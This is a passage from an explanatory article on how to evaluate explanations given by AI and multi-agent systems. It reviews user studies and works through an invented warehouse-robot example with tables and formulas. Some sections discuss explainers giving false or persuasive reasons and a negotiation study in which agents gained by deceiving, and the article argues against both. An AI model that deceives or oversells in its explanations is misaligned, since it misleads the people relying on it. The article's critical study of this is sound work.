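| She teaches at 8 am and would be late | Yes | Her job and her timetable |
| She is paying $30, and he is paying $25 | Only if he thinks the order is unfair | Her fare |
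| Sharing saves him $10 | No, it explains why he should share | Nothing |

The fare comparison shows how fairness and envy affect relevance. Bob may accept the second stop more readily if he hears that Alice is paying more. If she were paying less, her fare would be just as relevant to fairness, but hearing about it might make him angrier.

Kraus and colleagues' other example is a program that schedules two teachers who each need four hours and can't teach at the same time. Alice can't teach after 2 pm. Bob can't start before 9 am or continue after 4 pm, and would like to finish by 3 pm. The program gives Alice 8 am to 12 pm and Bob 12 pm to 4 pm. They ask whether the program should tell Bob that Alice's limit is the reason, and whether it matters if the two are friends. Leaving out Alice's name would not protect her privacy, because she is the only other teacher. In a school with fifty teachers,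 telling Bob only that "a colleague could not teach later" might protect it.

Relevance also becomes harder to achieve with more agents. Each agent adds preferences and constraints that affected the decision, but only a few of them matter to any one person. Kraus and colleagues propose generating several explanations and using a learned model to choose the one that would satisfy the user most, but they report no experiment with this method. Even if every explanation is true, choosing the most satisfying one could mean that Bob always hears about the $10 and never learns why he gets out last.

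An evaluator also has to look for information that an explanation reveals indirectly. In the invented corridor case, E3 does not mention the urgency of B's parcel, but a reader can infer it from B's score. E2 reveals only that B's battery was low. If a parcel's urgency is private, perhaps because urgent parcels contain medicine, a customer could receive E2 but not E3.

### An experiment with people who got a bad deal

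Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, built a program that works out the alternative the asker has in mind and compares it with the actual decision. Suppose several people share a storage room, and Alice asks why her bed isn't in it. The program solves the problem again with her bed included, trying to keep the loss in quality and the other changes small. Bob's bed would have to be removed. Bob values his bed at 4 and Alice values hers at 2, so the total value to the group would fall by 2. A short explanation gives only that total, and a full one lists each change and its value.

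They tested the explanations on 207 computer science students. Each student considered two or three of four cases: shared storage, task allocation, wedding seating and vehicle routes. The result in every case was chosen to be very bad for the student. Students rated their satisfaction with the result and their desire to complain from 1 to 5, both before and after receiving an explanation. For comparison, some received only the apology "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated". The table gives average satisfaction first and average desire to complain second.

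| | Before | Apology | Short explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared storage | 1.52 / 4.32 | 1.58 / 4.11 | 2.20 / 3.79 | 2.77 / 2.97 |
| Task allocation | 1.79 / 3.82 | 1.63 / 4.00 | 2.70 / 2.67 | 2.59 / 2.89 |
| Wedding seating | 1.14 / 4.42 | 1.40 / 4.15 | 2.18 / 3.77 | 2.54 / 3.42 |
| Vehicle routes | 2.14 / 3.89 | 2.04 / 3.64 | 2.63 / 3.29 | 2.92 / 2.85 |

Both real explanations improved the ratings significantly more than the apology did, but average satisfaction stayed between 2.18 and 2.92, below the middle of the scale. This is reasonable, since the explanations did not change the result for students who had lost their place in the storage room.

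The experiment shows that an explanation's content matters more than its presence. But the apology contained no information, so the difference may not be due to relevance. A stronger control would be to give some students a true and equally detailed explanation of somebody else's complaint. A drop in complaints is also ambiguous, because some of those complaints might have been justified.

In a second experiment, 40 students and graduates compared these contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones, which described what the asker could have changed to get what she wanted. For shared storage, satisfaction rose from 1.37 to 2.68 with the contrastive explanations and to 2.19 with the counterfactual ones, and the desire to complain fell significantly more with the contrastive ones. For wedding seating, satisfaction fell from 3.23 to 3.09 with contrastive explanations and 3.00 with counterfactual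 ones. The seating results don't support Zehtabi and colleagues' conclusion that their explanations improve satisfaction more. The two kinds also answer different questions. Someone who wants to know whether the decision was fair needs a contrastive explanation, while someone who wants a better result next time may prefer a counterfactual one.

The full explanations told Alice how much Bob valued his bed. Zehtabi and colleagues leave privacy to future work but cite an experiment by Vasileiou, Xu and Yeoh in which people preferred explanations containing only information everybody already had.

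### Whether it arrives in time

An explanation is most useful while the person or agent receiving it can still act on it. In the invented corridor example, if robot A can take a detour, B's message has to arrive before A passes the turning. After that, the message is useful only for later meetings or to somebody studying the log. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) recommends explanations both before and after an agent acts, so that users learn the agent's limits, give better instructions and know whether they can contest or reverse what it did. The paper describes when to explain as an open research question.

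More frequent explanations are not necessarily better. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, studied a video game in which a person and an agent make soup together in a small kitchen. In a pilot with eight students, the agent announced its current task at every time step, which the students found confusing. The researchers then spaced the messages at least six seconds apart and limited them to four situations: when the person was in the way, when the agent started an essential task, when it had travelled a certain distance, and when it changed tasks.

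In the main experiment, 38 people each played four games of 80 seconds. Fourteen received no explanations, 14 read them on the screen and 10 heard them. People with explanations scored 114 on average and people without them scored 125, but the difference was not significant. Several readers did not notice the messages until the later games. The spoken messages were hard to miss, but listeners rated their bond with the agent at only 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for readers and 4.7 for people without explanations.

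Fernandes and Sardinha suspect that the agent's changes of plan caused the low rating. The agent chose its task again at every time step, so it often announced one thing and then did another, and one participant stopped relying on its messages. The messages were true when sent but out of date by the time the person could respond. The experiment cannot show whether the four triggers helped, because everyone who received explanations got them on the same schedule. To test this, the researchers could have sent another group the same number of messages at random moments.

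An evaluator can also measure timing from the logs. If 40 of 50 messages arrive before the receiver has to decide, and 30 of those are still true when it acts, then 60% of the messages were usable.

### What people value for different uses

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how important 12 properties of explanations are for different uses of a system. The participants were 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 online workers with experience of investing. Each expert considered one of five applications, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, while the online workers all considered an investment tool. The table gives some of the average ratings for both groups combined.

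| Property of the explanation | Learning what a system can do | Deciding with its advice | Auditing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True to how the system works | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Easy to understand | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Complete | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Helps the user to act | 3.78 | 3.97 | 3.34 |
| Tailored to the user | 3.94 | 3.58 | 2.87 |
| Contains only what is necessary | 3.58 | 3.09 | 2.84 |
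| New or surprising | 2.75 | 3.18 | 2.73 |

The experts considered different applications, but the use of the explanation made a significant difference and the application did not. An evaluator could take this as a reason to plan by use rather than by industry. For example, an auditor at a hospital may want much the same kind of explanation as an auditor at a bank, and a different kind from a doctor at the same hospital.

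The experts and the online workers disagreed most about tailoring. The experts gave it 3.14 overall, the second-lowest average of the 12 properties, while the online workers gave it 3.88. Researchers who design an evaluation without asking users may leave tailoring out. But these ratings are opinions from small groups about imagined uses, and Liao and colleagues warn that people's actual behaviour may differ. New information got a low rating, for example, but people may still learn more from explanations that include it.

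The best kind of reason can also depend on the situation. In *Using Psychological Characteristics of Situations for Social Situation Comprehension in Support Agents*, Kola, Jonker and van Riemsdijk (2021) studied an imaginary assistant that tells a user which of two clashing meetings to attend. Its explanation could cite a plain fact, such as a colleague expecting her help, or the character of the meeting, such as it involving more duty. In an experiment with 190 people, when the meetings differed in duty, 57% found the explanation based on the meeting's character more satisfying and 36% preferred the plain fact. When the meetings differed in how stressful they were, 59% preferred the plain fact and 27% preferred the meeting's character. The researchers suggest that people dislike reasons with a negative tone. They took the scenarios from other people's descriptions of their own lives and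 wrote the explanations themselves, so participants were not judging advice about their own schedules.

### Adapting the explanation to the person

A system that tailors explanations to its users should aim for more than satisfying their preferences. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), people had to judge when an assistant was right or wrong. They made fewer mistakes when the system considered both their preferences and their performance than when it considered only their preferences or chose explanations at random. An evaluation of tailoring should therefore include a version that follows preferences alone, because almost any sensible method would look good compared with random explanations.

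*Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (2025) proposes adapting explanations to the user's state, with short summaries when her workload is high, early and calming explanations when she is under stress, and simpler ones when the task is unfamiliar. Most of these rules are plausible, and an evaluator could test them one at a time. But the rule of giving reassuring explanations to restore trust when the AI performs badly is risky, because a user whose system has just failed may be right to trust it less.

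Information about other agents can also seem more useful than it is. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) reports that when an agent shared its beliefs about its teammates' goals, people felt they collaborated better, but the team's performance did not improve. Adapting explanations to increase that feeling would not have improved performance either.

### Asking people whether an explanation was relevant

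Only the asker knows exactly what she wanted to find out, so her opinion of relevance is more useful than her opinion of truthfulness. The evaluator can ask whether the explanation answered her question, whether she already knew what it told her, and whether it came in time. Separate questions work better than a single rating because an explanation can answer her question fully but arrive too late to help.

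The main weakness of such ratings is that people may call a reason relevant because it is familiar. In the invented corridor case, a supervisor who assumes that urgent parcels go first might rate E1 above E2 because E1 fits her assumption.

In the first experiment by Kola and colleagues, with 100 people, participants disagreed with the assistant's choice of meeting in 27% of cases. In those cases, they found its explanation convincing only 22% of the time when it cited a plain fact, and 40% of the time when it cited the character of the meeting. So people seem to judge the decision along with the explanation. But some people apparently also want a new perspective. Participants wrote down their own reasons for choosing a meeting, and in 43% of the cases where the two could be compared, they preferred the kind of explanation they had not used themselves.

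Kola and colleagues also gave one group irrelevant reasons, such as that the user should attend a meeting because it is spring. Participants strongly disliked these, so people can recognise an obviously irrelevant reason. A harder test would give some askers a sensible, true explanation written for another person's question. For example, the supervisor would receive the answer about ties, and the customer would receive E2. If their ratings barely drop, they are probably rating how reasonable the explanation sounds rather than whether it answers their question.

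## Weighing the four criteria against each other

Different explanations often score best on different criteria, so an evaluator who has measured all four still has to choose one. In the invented corridor case, a supervisor again asks why robot A waited rather than robot B. E1 is the shortest explanation, readers of E2 make the best predictions, and only E3 is exact.

| Criterion | Measure | E1 | E2 | E3 |
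|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Does changing the cited cause let A go first? | No | Yes | Yes |
| | Fidelity | 78% | 97% | 100% |
| Interpretability | Readers' correct predictions | 72% | 92% | 80% |
| | Readers' satisfaction (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Conciseness | Words | 10 | 15 | 37 |
| Contextual relevance | Recall (needed factors stated) | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| | Precision (statements that bear on the question) | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 5 of 6 |

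### Three rules for choosing

A weighted sum multiplies each score by the importance of its criterion and adds the results. The scores have to be on the same scale, so suppose the evaluator converts them to numbers from 0 to 1. Suppose the evaluator also scores conciseness as 10 divided by the number of words and gives the four criteria equal weight.

| Measures in the sum | E1 | E2 | E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
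| Fidelity, predictions, conciseness, recall | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Fidelity, predictions, conciseness, precision | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Fidelity, satisfaction, conciseness, precision | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The weights are the same in every row, but the false explanation scores highest in the last one. Replacing two measures with others that look about as reasonable was enough to change the result.

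Schuff and colleagues advise against averaging scores, because the dimensions of quality may be useful on their own and have different scales. They ranked question-answering systems in several ways and got contradictory results. One system was the fourth-best real entry on the competition's official score but the worst on a measure of how well answers and explanations fit together.

Another rule is to set a minimum standard for truthfulness, reject whatever fails it, and choose among the rest by the purpose of the evaluation. If the standard is that changing the cited cause must change the outcome, E1 fails. The supervisor then gets E2, because readers of E2 predict better. Fidelity alone would be a poor standard here, because where batteries are low only one time in ten, E1 has 92% fidelity and would pass a 90% threshold.

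Schuff and colleagues recommend comparing options without weights by keeping every option that no other option beats. One option beats another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining options form the Pareto front. Changing the scale of a score does not change which options remain, and the method works for both ratings and counts.

In the invented corridor case, this rule eliminates none of the three explanations, so it does not help choose among them. E1 stays because it is the shortest, and E3 stays because it is the most faithful. The rule would eliminate a version of E2 padded with an apology, because that version would be longer than E2 and no better on any other criterion.

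Schuff and colleagues warn that the Pareto front stops separating options when there are many measures and few options. When they ranked 15 systems by six measures taken from people, eight shared first place, including an artificial system that gave random answers alongside the correct supporting facts. They also note that a developer can get a system onto the front by improving a single score. E1 is on the front because of its brevity and satisfaction rating. It therefore makes sense to apply the minimum standard first and then find the Pareto front among the explanations that pass.

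### How a penalty for length can favour a false explanation

The size penalty that Rosenfeld subtracts from a model's performance can also be subtracted from fidelity. With one rule free of charge, the score is

$$\text{score} = \text{fidelity} - \lambda \times \max(\text{rules} - 1,\ 0)$$

E1 has one rule, E2 has two and E3 has three, so their scores are

$$E1 = \frac{28}{36} \qquad E2 = \frac{35}{36} - \lambda \qquad E3 = 1 - 2\lambda$$

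E3 ranks first when λ is below 1/36 (about 0.03), E2 when λ is between 1/36 and 7/36 (about 0.19), and E1, which is false, when λ is above 7/36. With Rosenfeld's example value of 0.005, E3 would rank first.

λ is the amount of fidelity that an evaluator would give up to save one rule. Few people would knowingly give up 19 percentage points, so E1 may seem to be no threat. But the thresholds depend on the mix of situations. If each battery is low one time in ten, they fall to 0.01 and 0.07, and an evaluator who thought a simpler rule was worth eight points would choose E1.

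The thresholds also depend on how the evaluator counts rules. If she includes the tie rules that E1 and E2 needed for the fidelity test, E1 has two rules, and E2 and E3 have three each. E3 then beats E2, which was the best choice for the supervisor, at every value of λ, and E1 wins once λ exceeds 8/36, or about 0.22.

Choosing by satisfaction alone also selects E1. In both cases, a high score on something else makes up for naming the wrong cause. A minimum standard for truthfulness prevents this because it applies before anyone adds up the scores.

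### When a minimum standard is too strict

Rosenfeld would use a pass-or-fail score for explanations that serve legal, ethical or safety purposes, or that help researchers make discoveries. He argues that an explanation that doesn't follow the agent's logic gives no basis for calling the system safe or unbiased. For other purposes, he says lower fidelity might be acceptable.

The case against strict standards is strongest when every explanation a person could read is a simplification. Suppose a neural network with millions of parameters controls forty robots. Probably no sentence about it could meet a standard of 100% fidelity, and the people in the warehouse would have only their own guesses. Even in the invented corridor case, E2 would fail that standard, leaving only E3, whose readers predict less accurately.

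Any threshold below 100% is somewhat arbitrary. An explanation with 94.9% fidelity is hardly worse than one with 95.1%, but only the second passes a 95% threshold.

These are good reasons to accept a simplified rule, but they don't justify citing a false cause. E2 simplifies how the robots decide but is right about why A waited, and adding "usually" before "outranks" would remove most of the error in its rule. An evaluator can require that the cited cause pass the counterfactual test, and accept a simplified rule if it is labeled as one. If nobody can test the cause, the explanation should at least improve people's predictions and include a warning that the cause is unconfirmed.

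### Truth against ease

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, used a music recommender to test the common assumption that a simpler explanation is easier to learn from, even if it is less accurate. They distinguished soundness, how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system, from completeness, how much of the system the explanation as a whole describes.

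The program found artists through listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs by combining the predictions of 100 decision trees. The soundest explanation showed a few of the real trees. A less sound one showed a single tree trained to imitate them, and the least sound showed only one feature, such as loudness. The researchers varied completeness by changing how many similar listeners they showed and whether they included the program's confidence and an overview of the process.

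Seventeen people with no background in computer science each heard up to eight songs and said why they thought the program had chosen each one. Their score was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

Participants whose explanations were both very sound and very complete got three of the top four scores and trusted their explanations most. The researchers had expected medium soundness and medium completeness to work best, but most participants in that group scored near the bottom. High soundness with low completeness produced some of the worst scores. Participants given complete but unsound explanations had the second-highest average score and thought the explanations were most worth their effort, but they also gave the three lowest trust ratings. One participant in this group could not understand why the program kept citing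 only loudness.

With only four or five people in each group, one unusual participant could change the ranking. The scoring may also favour completeness, since people who read more about the system have more true things to say about it. The participants had sessions of up to two hours, whereas a warehouse worker may have ten seconds. The experiment is still a reason to test the full explanation before assuming people need a compromise, but it doesn't show that E3 would suit a worker in a hurry.

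Kulesza and colleagues suggest that if users don't think an explanation is worth reading, designers should reduce its soundness and keep its completeness. This advice is risky where mistakes have serious consequences, because participants trusted complete but unsound explanations least. Designers also couldn't tell from users' ratings whether an explanation was unsound or incomplete. When participants rated accuracy and completeness separately on 21-point scales, the two ratings differed by only 1.5 points on average, and those who received unsound explanations rated them slightly higher for accuracy than for completeness.

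### Good decisions against satisfaction

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (2012), Tintarev and Masthoff list seven possible aims of an explanation: showing how the system works, letting users correct it, earning their trust, helping them decide well, persuading them, saving them time, and satisfying them. Because these aims can conflict, Tintarev and Masthoff recommend choosing the main ones before designing or evaluating an explanation.

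To measure whether an explanation helps someone decide well, they use a method from Bilgic and Mooney:

1. The user reads the explanation and rates the film or camera.
2. She tries it.
3. She rates it again.

The explanation worked if the two ratings are close. If a film's rating drops from 5 to 3, the explanation oversold the film. Counting how many people accept a recommendation would miss this, because a persuasive explanation can lead people to accept things they will regret. Averaging the differences can also mislead. If one film's rating drops by two points and another's rises by two, the average is zero although both explanations failed, so the evaluator should also report the average size of the differences, regardless of direction.

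Tintarev and Masthoff expected explanations to work better if they mentioned the features each user cared about. In four studies of films and cameras, they found that this personalisation made explanations less effective at helping people judge the items, though it may have made people more satisfied. Two of the experiments used online reviews as a substitute for trying the product, but in another, participants watched the films. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations*, personalised explanations were not significantly more effective than the others, so the evidence of harm is not entirely consistent.

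Accurate expectations matter even more when several people choose together. Tintarev and Masthoff give the example of a system that recommends items to a group whose members have to compromise. Each member needs a fair idea of which options she will dislike as well as which she will enjoy. If an explanation oversells a film to one member, she may agree to watch it and then not enjoy it.

An explanation can be both pleasant and accurate, so this conflict is not inevitable. An evaluator who wants good decisions can rank explanations by the quality of the decisions they lead to, and use satisfaction to break ties.

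### Completeness against other people's privacy

When a decision depends on many people, a full explanation to one of them may reveal facts about the others. In *Contrastive Explainable Clustering with Differential Privacy*, Nguyen, Vetzler and colleagues (2025) consider a city that places ambulance stations close to the people who need them. A resident asks why there is no station near her. The program finds the best set of locations, repeats the calculation with one station fixed where she wants it, and tells her how much the total cost would rise, which depends on where everyone else lives.

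Differential privacy limits how much an output can reveal about any one person. If $X$ and $X'$ are two sets of data that differ in one person's record, a procedure $M$ satisfies it when, for every set of possible outputs $S$,

$$\Pr[M(X) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(X') \in S]$$

A small ε means strong privacy. At ε = 0.1, changing one person's record can make any output at most about 11% more likely. Procedures usually achieve this by adding random noise.

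The privacy losses from separate answers add up. If a thousand residents each ask a question and the total allowance is ε = 1, each answer can use only 0.001, and the noise will probably overwhelm it. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by using the allowance once, to create a noisy summary of the data on which any set of stations has roughly the same cost as on the real data. They calculate every explanation from that summary, so further calculations reveal nothing more about the other residents. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) applies the same principle to groups of data described by a tree of simple thresholds. Building the tree causes no further privacy loss as long as the method doesn't use the original data again.

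The mathematical guarantee is limited. When cost is measured as the sum of the distances, a common choice, Nguyen and colleagues prove that each calculated cost is at most about eight times the best possible cost, plus an allowance for noise. But the explanation is the difference between two such costs, and it could be badly wrong even if each cost is within its limit. They also prove that the difference will very probably be positive if the resident's choice would make the best possible cost more than about eight times as high, but few requests would raise it that much. For smaller increases, they expect a positive difference most of the time but do not offer the same proof.

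The experiments are more encouraging, since on the data shown in most detail, the average explanation stayed fairly stable as the privacy setting changed. However, a stable average doesn't show that each resident received an accurate answer, and no residents took part. Gilad, Milo and colleagues (2025) note in *Demonstration of DPClustX* that privacy noise makes groups of data harder to interpret, so it would be useful to test whether people draw the right conclusions from noisy explanations.

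This solution works when a decision depends on many people, but in the invented corridor case the decision depends on only one other robot. At ε = 0.1, the explainer could be at most about 11% more likely to say "B's battery was low" when the battery really was low than when it was good, so the supervisor would learn almost nothing from the message. If one party's private fact decided the outcome, the explainer has to reveal it, withhold the explanation, or get that party's permission.

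### Honesty against persuasion

A false explanation can be easier to accept than a true one because it can fit what the listener already believes. In the invented corridor case, a worker might think that urgent parcels always go first and be unable to see the parcels' labels or the batteries. A true explanation such as E2 has to correct her about both B's battery and the rule. E1 needs only one false statement, that B's parcel was more urgent, for A's waiting to make sense to her. If Chakraborti and colleagues had allowed false corrections in their search for the smallest set, the search could have returned false explanations because they were shorter.

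With E1, the worker accepts that A should wait and doesn't interfere, which is the right result. But she will also expect the wrong robot to go first at many later meetings, which E2 would have avoided with five more words. The case for lying is stronger in an emergency that leaves no time for the real reason, but even then "Leave the corridor now" is shorter than any false reason, and the explanation can follow later.

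Explainers with their own interests are harder to deal with because their purpose may be to persuade. Woodgate and colleagues cite a study of negotiation in which people who withheld information got better results for themselves, partly by deceiving more. An evaluator who asked only the persuaded party whether the explanation was convincing would reward this behaviour. Evaluators should measure persuasion separately and never count it towards quality, since a convincing explanation is valuable only if it is true.

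Lying can also make people distrust the explainer. The people who saw the unsound music explanations noticed that something was wrong and stopped trusting the explanations, although nobody had tried to deceive them. A worker who later saw the label on B's parcel might reasonably doubt the robots' true explanations too.

### Openness against the group's results

A true explanation can also do harm because everyone believes it and acts on it. Woodgate and colleagues warn that when agents are purely self-interested, giving more of them more information can help each pursue its own goals more efficiently but leave the group worse off, as when drivers all learn of the same alternative road.

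In the invented corridor case, suppose that both robots learn from E3 that a low battery adds two points, and that each can choose to let its battery run down. Waiting costs a robot 60 seconds, and a low battery costs it 10 seconds per meeting because it drives more slowly. If all nine combinations of urgency are equally likely, the average delays per meeting are:

| | B keeps its battery charged | B lets its battery run low |
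|---|---|---|
| A keeps its battery charged | A 40 s, B 20 s | A 60 s, B 10 s |
| A lets its battery run low | A 17 s, B 53 s | A 50 s, B 30 s |

Each robot loses less time with a low battery, whatever the other does, so two self-interested robots will both run their batteries down. The extra points then cancel out, and each robot loses 10 seconds more per meeting than if both had stayed charged.

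E2 would cause the same problem, because it also reveals that a low battery wins. E1 is false and would protect the group, but that is a poor argument for it, because the fault is in the scoring rule. The warehouse could limit how often a robot may claim the two points and then explain the rule honestly. If the warehouse cannot change the rule, it may have to explain the rule to the supervisor but not to the robots, which works only as long as the supervisor has no interest in one robot's results.

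Openness can help or hurt a group, depending on which information agents receive and what they want. According to Woodgate and colleagues, seeing one another's past choices helps group members keep cooperating. But when agents can see who belongs to their own "tribe", they cooperate more within it and turn against outsiders.

### Where layers and follow-up questions help

A layered explanation starts with a short answer and adds detail on request. In an interactive explanation, the person receiving it chooses what to ask next. Woodgate and colleagues describe systems in which people can ask "what if?" questions, challenge the reasons they receive and give feedback.

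Presenting an explanation in layers removes much of the conflict between truth and ease of understanding. In the invented corridor case, the robots could show E2 first and open E3 when someone taps the screen. The top layer still has to be true, because many people will read no further. In the music experiment, participants mostly used the concrete sheets about particular songs and artists and seldom used the overview of the process, although half of those who did use it described the process correctly. Kulesza and colleagues suggest letting people move from a concrete explanation to a more general one when they want to. Nobody tested this layered version, and it would not help someone who has to decide before she can open the second layer.

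Follow-up questions can also reduce the conflict between satisfying users and helping them decide well, if users ask about what a flattering explanation left out. A film recommender could mention a user's favourite actor first and let her ask about the film's weaknesses. But a satisfied user has little reason to ask, so the first explanation should include any weakness that would change her decision.

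Privacy becomes harder to protect when people can ask more questions, since several harmless answers may together reveal a private fact. Nguyen and colleagues' method avoids this for the questions that its noisy summary can answer. Openness also remains harmful, because a self-interested robot will open every layer that might help it win. Both robots will keep losing time unless the rule, their goals or the recipient of the explanation changes.

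### A one-page form for reporting an evaluation

Readers of an evaluation need to see how the evaluator reached her choice. The form below records the purpose, the audience, the origin of each explanation, an objective and a subjective measure of each criterion, the rule for combining them, and the uncertainty. Its results are all invented, and numbers listed in threes refer to E1, E2 and E3 in that order.

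| Field | Corridor case |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Choose what the robots display when a supervisor asks why A waited rather than B |
| Audience | Supervisors who know the parcels and batteries but not the scoring rule; 30 read each explanation |
| Origin | E1: an onlooker's guess. E2: a technician's summary of the scoring code. E3: the scoring code, with both scores filled in |
| Truthfulness, objective | Counterfactual test: fail, pass, pass. Fidelity over all 36 combinations: 78%, 97%, 100% |
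| Truthfulness, subjective | Found it convincing: 25, 24, 22 of 30 |
| Interpretability, objective | Correct predictions: 72%, 92%, 80% |
| Interpretability, subjective | Satisfaction, 1 to 5: 4.2, 4.0, 3.1 |
| Conciseness, objective | Words: 10, 15, 37 |
| Conciseness, subjective | Said it contained something they did not need: 2, 4, 19 of 30 |
| Relevance, objective | Needed factors stated: 0, 2, 1 of 2 |
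| Relevance, subjective | Said it answered their question: 24, 27, 20 of 30 |
| Rule, fixed in advance | Reject any explanation that fails the counterfactual test, then choose the one with the most correct predictions |
| Choice | E2 |
| Uncertainty | E2's lead over E3 in predictions: 12 points, give or take 6. Fidelity assumes that all combinations are equally common. One technician listed the needed factors |

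The margin in the last row assumes that readers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. With $n$ readers per explanation and a standard deviation of $s$, the 95% margin for the difference between two averages is about

$$1.96 \times s \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

This gives a margin of 6 points for predictions, so E2's lead over E3 is unlikely to be chance. If satisfaction ratings had a standard deviation of 0.9, their margin would be about 0.5. E1 leads E2 in satisfaction by only 0.2, so an evaluator who chose E1, the false explanation, for its higher rating might have been relying on chance.
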